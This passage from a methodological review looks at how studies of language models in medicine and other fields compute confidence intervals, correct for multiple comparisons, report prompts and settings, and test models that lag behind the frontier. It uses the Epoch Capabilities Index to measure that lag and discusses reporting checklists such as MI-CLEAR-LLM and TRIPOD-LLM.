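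Some audits ask each question many times and calculate intervals as if every answer came from a different question. Morales Morillo, Iturralde Fernández and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of ChatGPT-4 as an Auxiliary Tool*, put 30 questions about orthodontic X-rays to ChatGPT-4, 30 times each. They graded 34.1% of the 900 answers as fully correct and gave an interval of 31.0% to 37.2%, which would be right for 900 separate questions. But whether an answer was fully correct depended mostly on the question, with fourteen questions never getting a fully correct answer and seven getting one every time. Judging by that spread, an interval based on the 30 questions would run from roughly 19% to 50%, about five times as wide. *Diagnostic accuracy and repeatability of ChatGPT using textual and radiographic data*, which tested ChatGPT-5 on 30 dental cases with 30 runs each, also has intervals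 based on 900 answers, such as 96.0% to 98.2%.

Lisboa, Braido and colleagues (2025) were more careful in *Performance of five free large language models in dental trauma*. They put 60 true-or-false questions to five chatbots every day for 30 days, with and without an added instruction, and collected 18,000 answers. Microsoft's Copilot did best, with 91% correct. The researchers calculated its confidence interval from the 60 questions, which gave 84% to 98%. Using the 1,800 answers behind that score would have given about 90% to 92%.

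Their comparisons between chatbots are less convincing. They conclude that Copilot outperformed Google's Gemini, which scored 86%, but that gap amounts to about three questions in 60. Their statistical model accounted for some questions being harder than others but, as they describe it, not for a question being hard for one chatbot in particular. Getting the same answer to the same question for 30 days therefore still counted as a good deal of evidence. The ranking is credible for those 60 questions but much less so for dental trauma in general. NIST warns that two models can differ significantly on a fixed set of questions but not on the wider population of questions.

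Questions can also be related without being repeats, for instance when an audit asks six things about each patient. Miller gives the example of a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, where allowing for the shared passages made the standard error about three times as large.

Repeated runs are still useful. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one run per question to ten cuts the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 points to 7.5. The example assumes that the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, which gives a correlation of only a third between runs on the same question. Repeated runs also show how consistent a model is. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026), a study from outside medicine, gives models five attempts at each of 15 programming tasks and reports the chance that a model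 succeeds several times in a row. It bases its intervals on the 15 tasks and reports that intervals based on attempts are typically about 1.5 times narrower. Readers can judge such results only if they know how many times each question was asked, but fewer than a quarter of the radiology papers that Suh and colleagues examined state this.

### Comparing many models at once

Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if a gap at least that large would turn up less than 5% of the time between two equally good models (p < 0.05). An audit of four chatbots has six pairs to compare, each of which could produce a false alarm. If the six tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26%. The tests are not quite independent, because each model appears in three pairs. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model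 Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models 2,000 times and found a false winner in 19% of the simulations.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 0.05 limit by the number of comparisons. Mandujano Reyes tried it on real results from six small models that had answered the same 1,497 questions and scored between 23.8% and 29.1%. Five of the 15 pairs looked significant at 0.05, and three were still significant at the corrected limit of 0.0033. Under another defensible method, one of those three had a p-value of 0.0034, just above the limit.

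Few radiology papers take this precaution. Suh and colleagues found 82 that compared three or more readers (models or people). Only 11 used a statistical method suited to multiple comparisons, and only 15 corrected their p-values. Six of the 11 used Cochran's Q test, which is run before comparing pairs, to check whether readers who answered the same questions differ at all.

Four papers said they left out the correction because their work was exploratory. That is a fair reason if the authors present their results as leads for others to test, but a poor one if the abstract names one chatbot as the best. Correction requires more questions: with 15 comparisons, the 290 per model in the earlier example become about 530. A small audit that corrects properly will often find no significant difference, which may be the right conclusion.

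Other audits show that the work is manageable. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* used 63 questions, with paired tests and a Bonferroni correction. *Accuracy and response repeatability of three large language models* tested Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.3 and Claude 3.5 on 60 dentistry questions. Each model gave 540 answers, and they scored 98.9%, 98.3% and 97.8%. The paper treated the answers to each question as a group and found no significant difference between the models. Free software such as *evalci* (2026) now does the corrections, confidence intervals for grouped answers and power calculations.

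### What a small study can still show

A small audit can still reveal dangerous advice. If a chatbot tells a patient with a fever and a blocked kidney to drink water and wait, that one reply proves that it can give such advice, whatever the sample size. Safety work in many fields starts from single cases like this.

One bad reply can show that a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous advice about a blocked kidney, but not that it often does, or that other chatbots do. Estimating how often requires a larger sample, or several small studies similar enough to combine. The reply also has to be wrong by a standard that other specialists would accept, and researchers should publish the exact prompt and reply so that readers can check.

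The failure should also recur, since a chatbot that gives a bad reply once in a thousand runs is a different problem from one that gives it every time. Repeated runs add little to an overall score, but they are very useful for showing whether a failure recurs. In Morales Morillo and colleagues' study, ChatGPT-4 answered four questions incorrectly on all 30 runs, which came from two accounts and different times of day. By the rule of three, it would have answered each of them correctly at most about 10% of the time. Two of the four were about X-rays at the end of orthodontic treatment, so the study found a specific, repeatable gap with very few questions. The prompt asked for short answers only, and longer answers might have been better.

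Researchers can also look for failures by choosing questions they expect the chatbot to answer badly. This is a sensible method, but it makes the percentage of good answers meaningless. If the urologists try 200 questions and publish the 30 with the worst replies, they have documented 30 replies that a patient could receive, but their score of 0 out of 30 doesn't show how the chatbot usually performs.

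## What the papers report about prompts and settings

Morales Morillo and colleagues described the instruction that limited the length of ChatGPT-4's answers about orthodontic X-rays, so readers can object that the model might have done better with longer answers. When a paper leaves out the prompt and the settings, readers can't tell whether a poor score reflects the model or the way the researchers used it.

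### How settings change the answer

A model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a score for every possible next token, turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random using those probabilities. The *temperature* setting controls how often it draws less likely tokens. At temperature T, a token with score z has a probability proportional to exp(z/T).

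Suppose a patient asks whether to cut out calcium. At a temperature of 1, the model has an 80% chance of starting its reply with "No" and a 20% chance of starting with "Yes", or odds of 4 to 1. Halving the temperature to 0.5 squares the odds to 16 to 1, which gives "No" a 94% chance. Raising the temperature to 2 lowers the odds to 2 to 1, or a 67% chance. Urologists who asked the question five times would have about a one-in-three chance of getting "No" every time at a temperature of 1, and about a three-in-four chance at 0.5. Each token also depends on the ones before it, so one early difference can change the rest of the reply.

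Other settings affect the same draw. Top-p and top-k remove the least likely tokens beforehand, and a fixed random seed makes the sequence of draws repeatable. People who use a company's API can often set these themselves, though some reasoning models don't allow it. Visitors to a chatbot's website usually can't see them. A temperature of 0 should in theory give the same reply every time, but small differences in how the hardware does the arithmetic can still change which token is chosen when two are almost equally likely. Gringras and Salahshoor cite work on mathematical reasoning in which the seed, the formatting of the prompt and the hardware could change the ranking of the leading models.

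The wording of the prompt can also matter a lot, as it did when Martínez retested GPT-4 on the bar exam. *Large language models for neurology*, a short review, describes a smaller example. GPT-4 read 41 patients' own descriptions of their seizures, 16 from people with epilepsy and 25 from people with functional or dissociative seizures, which look similar but have a different cause. Its balanced accuracy at telling the two apart (the average of its success rates on each group, so guessing gives 50%) was 57%. One worked example in the prompt raised this to 64%, and further examples didn't help. Three experienced neurologists averaged 71%.

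On the same cases, the same model was 14 points behind the specialists without the example and 7 points behind with it. But with only 41 patients, a 7-point gain is a net change of two to four cases, and a different 41 might have shown no gain.

Models newer than GPT-4 also respond to changes in the prompt. In *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice* (2026), Marvin Kopka and Markus Feufel tried prompts based on how human experts make decisions, to correct chatbots' tendency to send people with minor complaints to a doctor or an emergency department. They tested ten ChatGPT models, including some from the GPT-5 series, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Reasoning like a human*. An audit of such advice with a bare prompt would therefore partly measure a tendency that a different prompt can reduce.

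Reasoning effort, which sets how much a model reasons before it answers, also makes a difference. Gringras and Salahshoor tested this while choosing a model to sort papers for their survey. They gave DeepSeek's V4 Flash the same 450 papers and prompt at two effort levels, "high" and "max", and compared its labels with a reference set based on two people's coding. Agreement was lower at "high" on all five questions they scored. For example, on whether an abstract's conclusion was about AI in general, Cohen's kappa was 0.66 at "high" and 0.72 at "max". Any one of these gaps could be noise, but the two versions differed only in effort level, a setting that many papers never mention.

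A chatbot with web search turned on may find one version of a guideline today and a revised one a month later, so the date of the test matters even if the model behind the product name stays the same. *Cultural bias in large language models' ability to follow neuroradiology guidelines* (2026) separates several of these effects. The researchers asked which scan a patient should have, first giving only the clinical description. They repeated the questions 24 hours later and again in French. In other versions they named the guideline to follow, turned on web search or attached the guideline as a PDF. An ordinary audit would use only one of these versions and report its score as the chatbot's adherence to guidelines.

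Several settings that each lower a score a little can together lower it a lot. Nine settings that each lower a score by 5% would leave 63% of it (0.95⁹), and nine that each lower it by 10% would leave 39%. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate this effect for SWE-Bench Verified, a test in which models fix bugs in existing software. They start from Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% and apply nine downgrades, such as removing tools or reasoning, which bring it down to 9.9%. This is not strong evidence, because only three of the nine steps come from measurements on that test, and in each of those the model changes along with the setting. The other six are estimates. The multiplication also assumes that the settings act independently, but a model that reasons for longer might partly make up for having no tools.

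### What the papers disclose

Four teams have counted how many papers report these details. *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* (Huo, Boyle and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 137 studies that asked chatbots for medical advice, much as the urologists did. *Adherence of Studies on Large Language Models for Medical Applications* (Ko, Heo and colleagues, 2025) covered 159 papers from the most-cited 10% of medical journals. Suh and colleagues checked their 246 radiology papers for the same kind of information. Gringras and Salahshoor had a language model read the full text of about 4,760 papers from several fields.

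| Share of papers reporting | Huo and colleagues | Ko and colleagues | Suh and colleagues | Gringras and Salahshoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers up to | October 2023 | June 2024 | December 2024 | April 2026 |
| Model version | 0.7% | 96.9% | 27.6% | not counted |
| Date of the test | 39.4% | 50.9% | 35.8% | 18.4% |
| Full prompt | 67.9% | 49.1% | 41.1% | 71.9% (general approach only) |
| Number of runs | 35.0% | 15.7% | 22.8% | not counted |
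| Temperature or similar | 1.5% | not counted | 13.8% or 16.7% | not counted |
| Web or tool access | not counted | 6.3% | not counted | 5.6% (where the model could use tools) |

(Suh and colleagues give both figures for temperature, one in their text and one in their table.)

The share of studies counted as reporting the model version ranges from under 1% to nearly 97%, so the reviews can't all have counted the same thing. Huo and colleagues found a full description of the version in one of 137 studies. They add in a footnote that 59 of the studies on ChatGPT gave the model number, 3.5 or 4. Accepting the model number as a version would have raised their figure to 43%. Suh and colleagues looked for the exact version. Ko and colleagues define the term more loosely and probably accepted "GPT-4", since they counted 154 of their 159 papers as reporting the version, while only 81 gave a date.

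The choice of journals also accounts for some of the difference. Eighteen of Ko and colleagues' papers were on radiology. Of these, 78% gave the full prompt and 61% gave the date, against 41% and 36% in Suh and colleagues' wider group from the same specialty, which suggests that leading journals get better reporting. All 18 also gave a version, against 28% of the wider group. That gap is much larger than the other two, so a looser definition of what counts as giving a version probably explains part of it, but 18 papers are too few to say how much.

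The strict figures are more useful to someone who wants to know which model a study tested, because "GPT-4" covered several builds over more than a year. A date helps to narrow them down, and a paper that gives a product name, a date and the route of access is often good enough. Of the 93 papers about writing or processing radiology reports, 20 gave both an exact version and a date.

Gringras and Salahshoor found the fewest dates, partly because they instructed the language model not to accept nine substitutes, such as the date of submission or the cutoff of the model's training data. Their collection was also much more mixed. Dates appeared in 28% of the medical papers but only 5% of those on coding. The missing dates may matter less in coding, because researchers in that field often download a model or call a dated build through an API, and neither changes from month to month. Papers that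 mainly tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google had about three to five times the odds of giving a date compared with papers on less common models. Reporting didn't improve over the years. For papers without a date, Gringras and Salahshoor had to assume that the test took place 180 days before publication, which affects their estimates of how old the models were.

Huo and colleagues found the full prompt more often than the other medical teams did, probably because of the kind of study they reviewed. When the urologists type a patient's question into a chatbot, that question is the whole prompt, so a list of 30 questions in an appendix is enough. A radiologist who asks a model to summarise scan reports may need a page of instructions. Even a full transcript leaves out the company's hidden instructions. Only 34% of the papers Ko and colleagues reviewed made clear whether each question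 had its own session. The 49.1% in the table is also a lenient count, because they included papers that provided at least one element of the exact wording.

Papers generally report repeated runs poorly. Of the 246 papers Suh and colleagues reviewed, 56 gave the number of attempts. Of those, 51 had made more than one, and only 28 analysed how well the replies agreed. The 190 papers that gave no number may have asked each question once, or asked several times and kept the best reply, a risk of selective reporting that Suh and colleagues also raise.

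Gringras and Salahshoor also checked whether each paper reported all the settings that applied to its model. They looked at six, including the prompting approach, the reasoning mode, tools and any software that lets the model plan or check its work. Of 3,052 papers, 36 (1.18%) reported all that applied. The rate was 2.4% in coding and 1.3% in medicine. None of the 705 education papers or 84 law papers did so, though with so few law papers, the true rate in law could be as high as 4%. Among 524 papers on models that can reason, 21.2% stated whether reasoning was on.

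The 1.18% rate somewhat overstates the problem. Many authors don't mention tools because they didn't use any, and their papers count as failures even if a reader could guess the set-up correctly. But that guess has become less safe, because a chatbot's website can search the web or switch to a reasoning model without the user asking. The rates for single items, such as the date, are easier to interpret than the combined rate.

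All four teams have some stake in finding poor reporting. Chong Hyun Suh co-wrote both the radiology review and Ko and colleagues' paper, and helped write one of the checklists they used. Huo and colleagues carried out their review partly to inform another checklist, and Gringras and Salahshoor propose a third. That is a reason to look closely at their definitions, such as that of the model version. It matters less for a plain fact such as whether a paper gives a date, and none of the teams found that more than about half of papers did.

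### What the checklists require

A *reporting guideline* is an agreed list of what a paper of a given type must state. Medicine has had them for decades, most famously for randomised trials, and several groups have written them for studies of language models.

MI-CLEAR-LLM, published online in September 2024, is the shortest of the reporting checklists for medicine. It covers studies of how accurate a model is in health care. Under its six items, authors should identify the model, including its version, maker, training cutoff, test date and whether it could search the web. They should also explain how they dealt with randomness, give the prompts word for word, and state whether each question had its own conversation. The other two items are how they tested and revised the prompts, and whether the test questions could have been in the training data. Ko and colleagues split the six items into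 14 parts and found that the typical paper covered six parts and the two best papers covered 11.

TRIPOD-LLM is much longer, with 19 main items and 50 subitems. It extends a guideline for prediction models, such as a formula that estimates a patient's risk of a heart attack. Gringras and Salahshoor argue that it omits most of the details that determine which system a study tested, such as the snapshot, the date and the reasoning mode. The omission may be smaller than they suggest, because Suh and colleagues drew on both TRIPOD-LLM and MI-CLEAR-LLM when they chose which details to look for.

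CHART, the Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool, fits the urologists' study best because it is designed for studies of chatbots' health advice. Its 12 items and 39 subitems cover the model, the prompts, how researchers asked the questions and how they judged the replies. Some checklists are narrower, such as *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* for studies of medical summaries.

There are fewer checklists outside medicine. Gringras and Salahshoor describe an eight-item checklist for software engineering and a 32-item one for any science that uses machine learning, but none for law, education or economics. They propose VERSIO-AI, a 13-item checklist for any study that tests a named model on a task. It requires authors to report the settings already mentioned, explain why they tested a small or a large model from the same family, and state whether their claim is about the best models available or only the one they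 tested.

Gringras and Salahshoor want journals to reject a paper without review if it lacks the exact model name, the scope of the claim or, where it applies, the reasoning mode. They estimate that reporting these details takes about two sentences. Under their separate specification for VERSIO-AI, journals would instead reject papers that lack the model version or the date. They acknowledge the conflict but haven't yet resolved it, so an editor adopting the checklist now would have to pick one rule. Requiring the date seems better for studies of chatbot websites, where the company may not show the exact model name.

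Most of this takes little effort. Without running any extra experiments, the urologists could write: "We sent each question five times, in a new conversation each time, to gpt-5.4-mini through OpenAI's API on 4 May 2026, at the default temperature, with reasoning effort set to low and no web search. Appendix 1 contains the full prompt." A reader would then know nearly everything that the four teams were looking for.

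### Whether the checklists help

Suh and colleagues compared 124 radiology papers published before 25 July 2024, when the TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline appeared online, with 122 published from then until the end of the year. The share that reported the full prompt fell from 51.6% to 30.3%, the only reporting difference that was still significant after they corrected for 27 comparisons. The share giving the exact model version went from 26.6% to 28.7%, and the share giving the test date went from 37.1% to 34.4%. Chance could easily explain both changes.

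The share of papers that gave only examples of their prompts rose from 25.8% to 40.2%, which accounts for about two-thirds of the fall in full prompts. A rise in papers that gave no prompt at all accounts for the rest. One guess is that prompts got longer, or that more of them contained hospital text that couldn't be published. Suh and colleagues found no trend within either of the two periods.

The comparison can't show that checklists fail, because most of the researchers in the "after" group had probably never seen either checklist. TRIPOD-LLM appeared as a preprint in July 2024, and Ko and colleagues still described it as unpublished when they wrote their paper that autumn. MI-CLEAR-LLM came out seven weeks after the preprint. Suh and colleagues point out that they sorted papers by publication date, and a paper published in September 2024 had usually gone to the journal months earlier.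 The comparison does show that reporting in radiology wasn't improving by itself.

The other medical reviews cannot show whether the checklists improved reporting, because Huo and colleagues searched in October 2023 and Ko and colleagues' papers end in June 2024, before any of the checklists existed. In Gringras and Salahshoor's collection, the share of papers reporting all applicable settings rose from 0.6% in 2023 to 1.2% in 2025 and 3.0% in the first months of 2026. The relative increase is real, but it rests on 36 papers in total, and the checklists may not have caused it.

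Comparing fields also gives little evidence that the checklists work. Medicine has the most guidelines, and its papers give dates more than five times as often as coding papers, but coding papers were more likely to report every setting. The two fields differ in so many other ways that this proves little. A better test would compare journals that require a checklist with similar journals that don't, using the date authors submitted their papers. It would also have to check the papers themselves, because an author can tick "prompt reported" and supply only an example.

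### Getting the same result twice

Reporting these details lets another team repeat the test. None of the four teams reran the studies they had counted, and Gringras and Salahshoor explicitly leave that to future work. Huo and colleagues judged that none of the 137 studies they reviewed described its model in enough detail to reproduce the experiment.

When a rerun of a poorly documented study gives a different score, the reason is hard to identify. The original researchers may have made a mistake, or the new team may have used another build, another temperature or a slightly different prompt. A matching score is easier to interpret. Martínez reran the multiple-choice half of the bar exam and got almost exactly the original result, but that test had an official answer key, and the model was well known and still available.

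Gringras and Salahshoor reran part of their own work, putting 600 papers through the same fixed prompt twice at a temperature of 0. In both runs, the model accepted 151 of the papers as evaluations of language models. The two runs agreed on whether the conclusion was about AI in general or about the models tested for 134 of those papers (88.7%). The model's stated confidence was only slightly lower on the 17 disagreements, averaging about 0.95 compared with 0.97 overall. Gringras and Salahshoor checked the explanations for the disagreements and concluded that most were borderline cases. They also note that their confidence intervals don't account for this variation between runs.

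If all 17 changed labels out of 151 had changed in the same direction, the share of papers making claims about AI in general would have moved by 11 points. If nine had changed one way and eight the other, it would have moved by less than one point. Total scores tend to be easier to reproduce than individual answers because some of the changes cancel out.

Unreported prompts and settings are a problem for small audits, whose most useful finding is often a single bad reply. Without the exact prompt and settings, another team may be unable to reproduce that reply, and once the company retires the model, nobody can. The published replies are then the only evidence left. Huo and colleagues found full transcripts of the replies in 65 of the 137 studies they reviewed (47.4%).

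## Which model was tested and how old it was

Even a paper that discloses every setting may describe a model that was well behind the best one of its day. Suppose the urologists did send their 30 questions to gpt-5.4-mini on 4 May 2026, with low reasoning effort and no web search. The *frontier model* on that date, the most capable one available to the public, was GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI had released eleven days earlier.

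The urologists' test differs from a test of GPT-5.5 Pro in three ways. It used GPT-5.4 Mini, which belongs to the previous generation. Companies sell each generation in several sizes at different prices, and Mini is smaller and cheaper than GPT-5.4 Pro. The urologists also limited the model's reasoning and didn't let it search.

Only a new test can close an age gap. A tier gap is usually due to money, and a cheap model can be the right choice, since many patients use whatever version is free. A settings gap can matter a great deal, and closing it might take one changed line in the urologists' program. Gringras and Salahshoor cite work by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, in which a better set-up made much more difference on some multi-step tasks than a newer version of the model did.

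### Scoring old and new models on one scale

Measuring the age and tier gaps requires a scale that covers both old and new models. A single test can't provide one, because questions that were hard for GPT-3.5 are too easy for today's best models, and GPT-3.5 would score near zero on questions hard enough to separate them. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), using the approach in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). The statistical method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams.

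Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly the score rises as capability moves above the difficulty. A program estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the benchmark scores alone, without using a model's release date or maker. Epoch then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) has 130 points and GPT-5 (August 2025) has 150.

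Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that the choice of 130 and 150 is arbitrary, so only differences between models mean anything. To show what a difference amounts to, the table applies the formula to a model 3.52 or 10.45 points behind the leader, two gaps that matter later in this section. It uses the slopes Epoch gives for two of its benchmarks, 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI.

| Points behind the leader | Leader scores 50%, slope 0.08 | Leader scores 50%, slope 0.21 | Leader scores 95%, slope 0.08 | Leader scores 95%, slope 0.21 |
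|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.52 | 43% | 32% | 93% | 90% |
| 10.45 | 30% | 10% | 89% | 68% |

A ten-point gap can matter much more on a hard test than on an easy one. An audit of routine patient questions is probably closer to an easy test.

On Epoch AI's list from August 2026, GPT-5.4 Mini has 149.3 points, GPT-5.4 Pro 158.6 and GPT-5.5 Pro 161.7. The urologists' model, GPT-5.4 Mini, was 12.4 points behind GPT-5.5 Pro. About 9 of those points came from choosing Mini and about 3 from the newer generation. The gap between models of the same generation varies. GPT-4o mini is only about two points below GPT-4o, but GPT-5.5 Instant is 15 points below GPT-5.5, and also below the original GPT-5. A paper that gives its model only as "GPT-5.5" could have tested either one.

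These numbers don't include the settings gap. For each benchmark, Epoch uses a model's best result under any settings, so a study that tested the frontier model with its reasoning off would count as having no gap.

The index also covers coding, mathematics, multi-step computer tasks, general knowledge and writing, but nothing specific to medicine, law or teaching. Epoch warns that a specialised model can score low and still be very good in its own field, and that companies can train towards the benchmarks. Even a top score on the index doesn't guarantee good work on a real job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two in the title, which have the highest scores on the index.

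### How far behind the tested models were

Gringras and Salahshoor used the index to score 12,668 papers. For each paper, they took the most capable model tested and subtracted its score from that of the frontier model on the date of the test. This favours the papers, because a study of five old models and one new one counts as a study of the new one.

The median gap was 10.45 points, and the middle half of the papers had gaps between 1.12 and 16.72. About one paper in six (17%) tested the frontier model. Gringras and Salahshoor calculated an average improvement of about 12.3 points across four pairs of successive models, such as Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the typical paper tested a model almost one generation behind.

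When Epoch launched the index, a gain of five points went with roughly a doubling of the length of task that a model could complete in METR's tests, so the 10.45-point gap would mean about a fourfold difference in task length. The gap looks smaller on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' replies and vote for the better one. Gringras and Salahshoor repeated their analysis with Arena ratings and found a median gap of 94 points, which by the usual formula means that people would prefer the frontier model's reply about 63% of the time.

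The median gap varied by field, from 3.09 points in scientific reasoning to 12.63 in education. The education figure equals the difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in Gringras and Salahshoor's data, so the median education paper probably tested GPT-3.5, or a model identified only as "ChatGPT", when GPT-4 was already available. The median was also 12.63 for journal articles, but 2.91 for papers on the preprint server arXiv.

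Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that the gap grew by 4.07 points a year. The frontier rose by about 12.5 points a year over the same period, so researchers did move to better models, but at roughly two-thirds of the speed needed to keep up.

The gap didn't grow steadily. Its median was 12.63 points for papers from 2023, 2.21 for those from 2024, and 14.01 for those from 2025 onwards. It probably dipped because few models were clearly better than GPT-4 until reasoning models arrived in September 2024. Epoch estimates that the frontier has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. But GPT-4o, with about 129 points, was still the most common model in papers published in early 2026, when the frontier was above 155.

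The frontier score then reached 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 and 162 with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data, now puts it at 174, a record set by Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic's announcement of that model, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), is dated 9 November. A paper on GPT-4o that comes out this winter will describe a model about 45 points behind the frontier.

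### How much the estimate depends on assumptions

For most papers, the gap rests on the assumption that the test took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. Gringras and Salahshoor also tried other intervals:

| Assumed time from test to publication | Median gap (points) | Growth per year (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.84 | 6.03 |
| 90 days | 12.63 | 5.12 |
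| 180 days | 10.45 | 4.07 |
| 270 days | 7.74 | 3.07 |
| 365 days | 3.83 | 1.83 |

The gap is positive and growing in every row, but the largest estimate is almost four times the smallest. The 180 days approximate the median time from submission to publication. Researchers also have to grade the replies and write the paper before submitting, so for journal articles the time from test to publication is probably longer than 180 days, and the gap on the day of the test smaller than estimated.

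The first row instead shows how far behind the model was when readers first saw the paper. Bedi and colleagues ran their test with altered exam questions in March and April 2025. Of the models they tested, o3-mini scored highest on the index, and it was still reasonably current, between one and six points behind the frontier. The article appeared in August, the month OpenAI released GPT-5, which put o3-mini 8.5 points behind.

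The 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model with an index score needed no assumption about timing. Their median gap was 3.52 points, about a third of the headline figure. This is close to the last row of the table and would fit a typical delay of about a year. But these papers may not be typical either. Medical papers give dates far more often than coding papers, and the papers with available full text lean towards 2023 and 2024, a period that includes the year when gaps were smallest. Careful authors may also choose newer models. A quarter of the dated papers showed no gap, while another quarter showed 12.63 points or more.

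Gringras and Salahshoor also assumed that the 1,897 papers in the main analysis that named the model only as "ChatGPT" had tested GPT-3.5 Turbo from June 2023. For 189 of these papers, the full text named the actual model. It was closer to the frontier than the assumed one in 119 cases, level with it in 70 and further away in none. The assumption therefore makes the tested models look further behind the frontier than they were.

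It is hard to say how much worse, because some papers name the model only as "ChatGPT". If that means GPT-4o in tests run after that model's release in May 2024, the overall median falls to 9.01 points. Leaving those papers out gives a median of 7.49. If "ChatGPT" always means the best OpenAI model available in ChatGPT at the time, the median drops to 2.21, but that assumption is too generous, since 46 of the 75 later papers whose full text named the model had used something older than GPT-4o.

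The assumption also affects the most striking examples of outdated research. Gringras and Salahshoor count 995 papers from 2025 and early 2026 whose best model was GPT-3.5 or older. Only 207 name GPT-3.5 or GPT-3, and most of the others use the name "ChatGPT". Some of them did test GPT-3.5 years after its release, but others probably used a newer model and didn't record which.

The separate estimate of the tier gap is weaker. Gringras and Salahshoor found 4,014 papers that tested a model when a better one from the same family, released within 90 days of it, was already available. The median difference was 12.63 points, but it had to be positive because they only looked at papers where a better model existed. In 2,588 of these papers, the pair was GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, whose release dates in the data are exactly 90 days apart. OpenAI gives GPT-4's release as one day earlier, which would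 exclude that pair and lower the median to 8.54. On another index, from the company Artificial Analysis, the median difference was zero.

The 90-day window also works less well now that new generations arrive every few months. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro 37 days after GPT-5.4 Mini, so under the rule the two would probably count as siblings, and the whole gap in the urologists' study would count as a difference in tier.

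The models in these papers were behind the frontier, and the gap grew over time. The evidence doesn't establish how large it was, but for the typical paper it was probably between 3 and 10 points on the day of the test, or between a quarter and most of a model generation.

### Evaluation lag

Bin Tareaf and colleagues define *evaluation lag* as the number of quarters between the release of the newest model a paper names and the paper's publication. If a paper names only a family, such as GPT-4, they use the family's latest release before publication, which gives the shortest lag consistent with the paper's wording. The mean lag still rose from 1.33 quarters in early 2023 to 6.08 in the second quarter of 2026.

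The lag grows even if researchers keep testing the same models, because a model that its company has stopped updating gets one quarter older every quarter. Bin Tareaf and colleagues calculated that if papers had kept the 2023 mix of model families, the lag would have grown by 0.753 quarters per quarter and reached nearly eleven quarters by mid-2026. It actually grew by 0.329 quarters per quarter, so moving to newer models offset about 56% of the expected growth (95% interval 50% to 65%).

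That resembles the two-thirds implied by Gringras and Salahshoor's figures, although the two teams measured different things. In both cases, researchers were switching to newer models, but not fast enough to stop the lag from growing. How fast it grew depends on how one reads vague model names. If every paper had used the earliest release of the model family it named, the lag would have grown by 0.673 quarters per quarter, twice as fast.

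Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, examined 40 papers published between July 2025 and July 2026. The newest model in each paper was a median of 281 days old at publication (range 11 to 939). The median was 395 days for the 25 journal articles and 56 days for the 14 preprints. Thirty-five of the 40 papers included at least one model family that already had a successor, and only three had clearly repeated any of their tests on a newer model.

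Iacono used ChatGPT to help find the papers, picked them for variety and coded them alone, so his percentages can't represent the whole literature. His small set does add detail. Three of the preprints went online on the same day in July 2026, and their newest models were between 455 and 722 days old, so even a paper posted quickly can be about an old model.

### Why trials tested older models

Randomised trials are usually the strongest evidence in medicine, but they tested some of the oldest models. In Bin Tareaf and colleagues' data, the median trial studied a model released 21 months earlier, compared with three months for the median preprint. After adjustment for publication date, trials were 4.62 quarters behind ordinary empirical studies. A second statistical method gave a smaller difference of 1.57 quarters, which was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

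Bin Tareaf and colleagues argue that trials lag behind new releases more because of which models they test than because trials take a long time. Of the 58 trials that named a model the researchers could date, 62% studied a family that had received no new release since the start of 2024, which they call discontinued, compared with 16% of preprints. Among papers on families that were still getting releases, trials were no further behind than other studies.

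That last comparison rests on 22 trials, 11 of which named GPT-4. GPT-4 counts as active because it had a release in 2024, and a paper that names it is treated as having used that latest release, so a short lag is partly built in. The comparison also doesn't clearly separate teams that chose an old model from teams whose model aged before they published. A team that started a trial with GPT-3.5 in the summer of 2023 had picked a widely used model, but if the results came out in 2025, the trial would count as a study of a discontinued family.

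Bin Tareaf and colleagues put "ChatGPT" in the same family as GPT-3.5, but some trials may have used a newer model under that name. Only half of the trials gave enough detail to identify the version, the lowest share of any type of empirical study. Bin Tareaf and colleagues' advice to treat the model as a replaceable part, with a rule for switching to a newer one, still holds because it would make a trial depend less on a single release.

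Most researchers don't say why they chose a particular chatbot. In Huo and colleagues' review of 137 studies of chatbot health advice, 121 gave no reason. In eight, the researchers were following up an earlier study, in four they mentioned availability, and in four they mentioned whether the model was open or closed. None said they chose a model because it was the best available or the one patients use most. But the review covers papers found by October 2023, when ChatGPT was the obvious choice, and 135 of the 137 studies tested it. Researchers have more reason to explain their choice now that dozens of models are available.

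### When the model changes but the name doesn't

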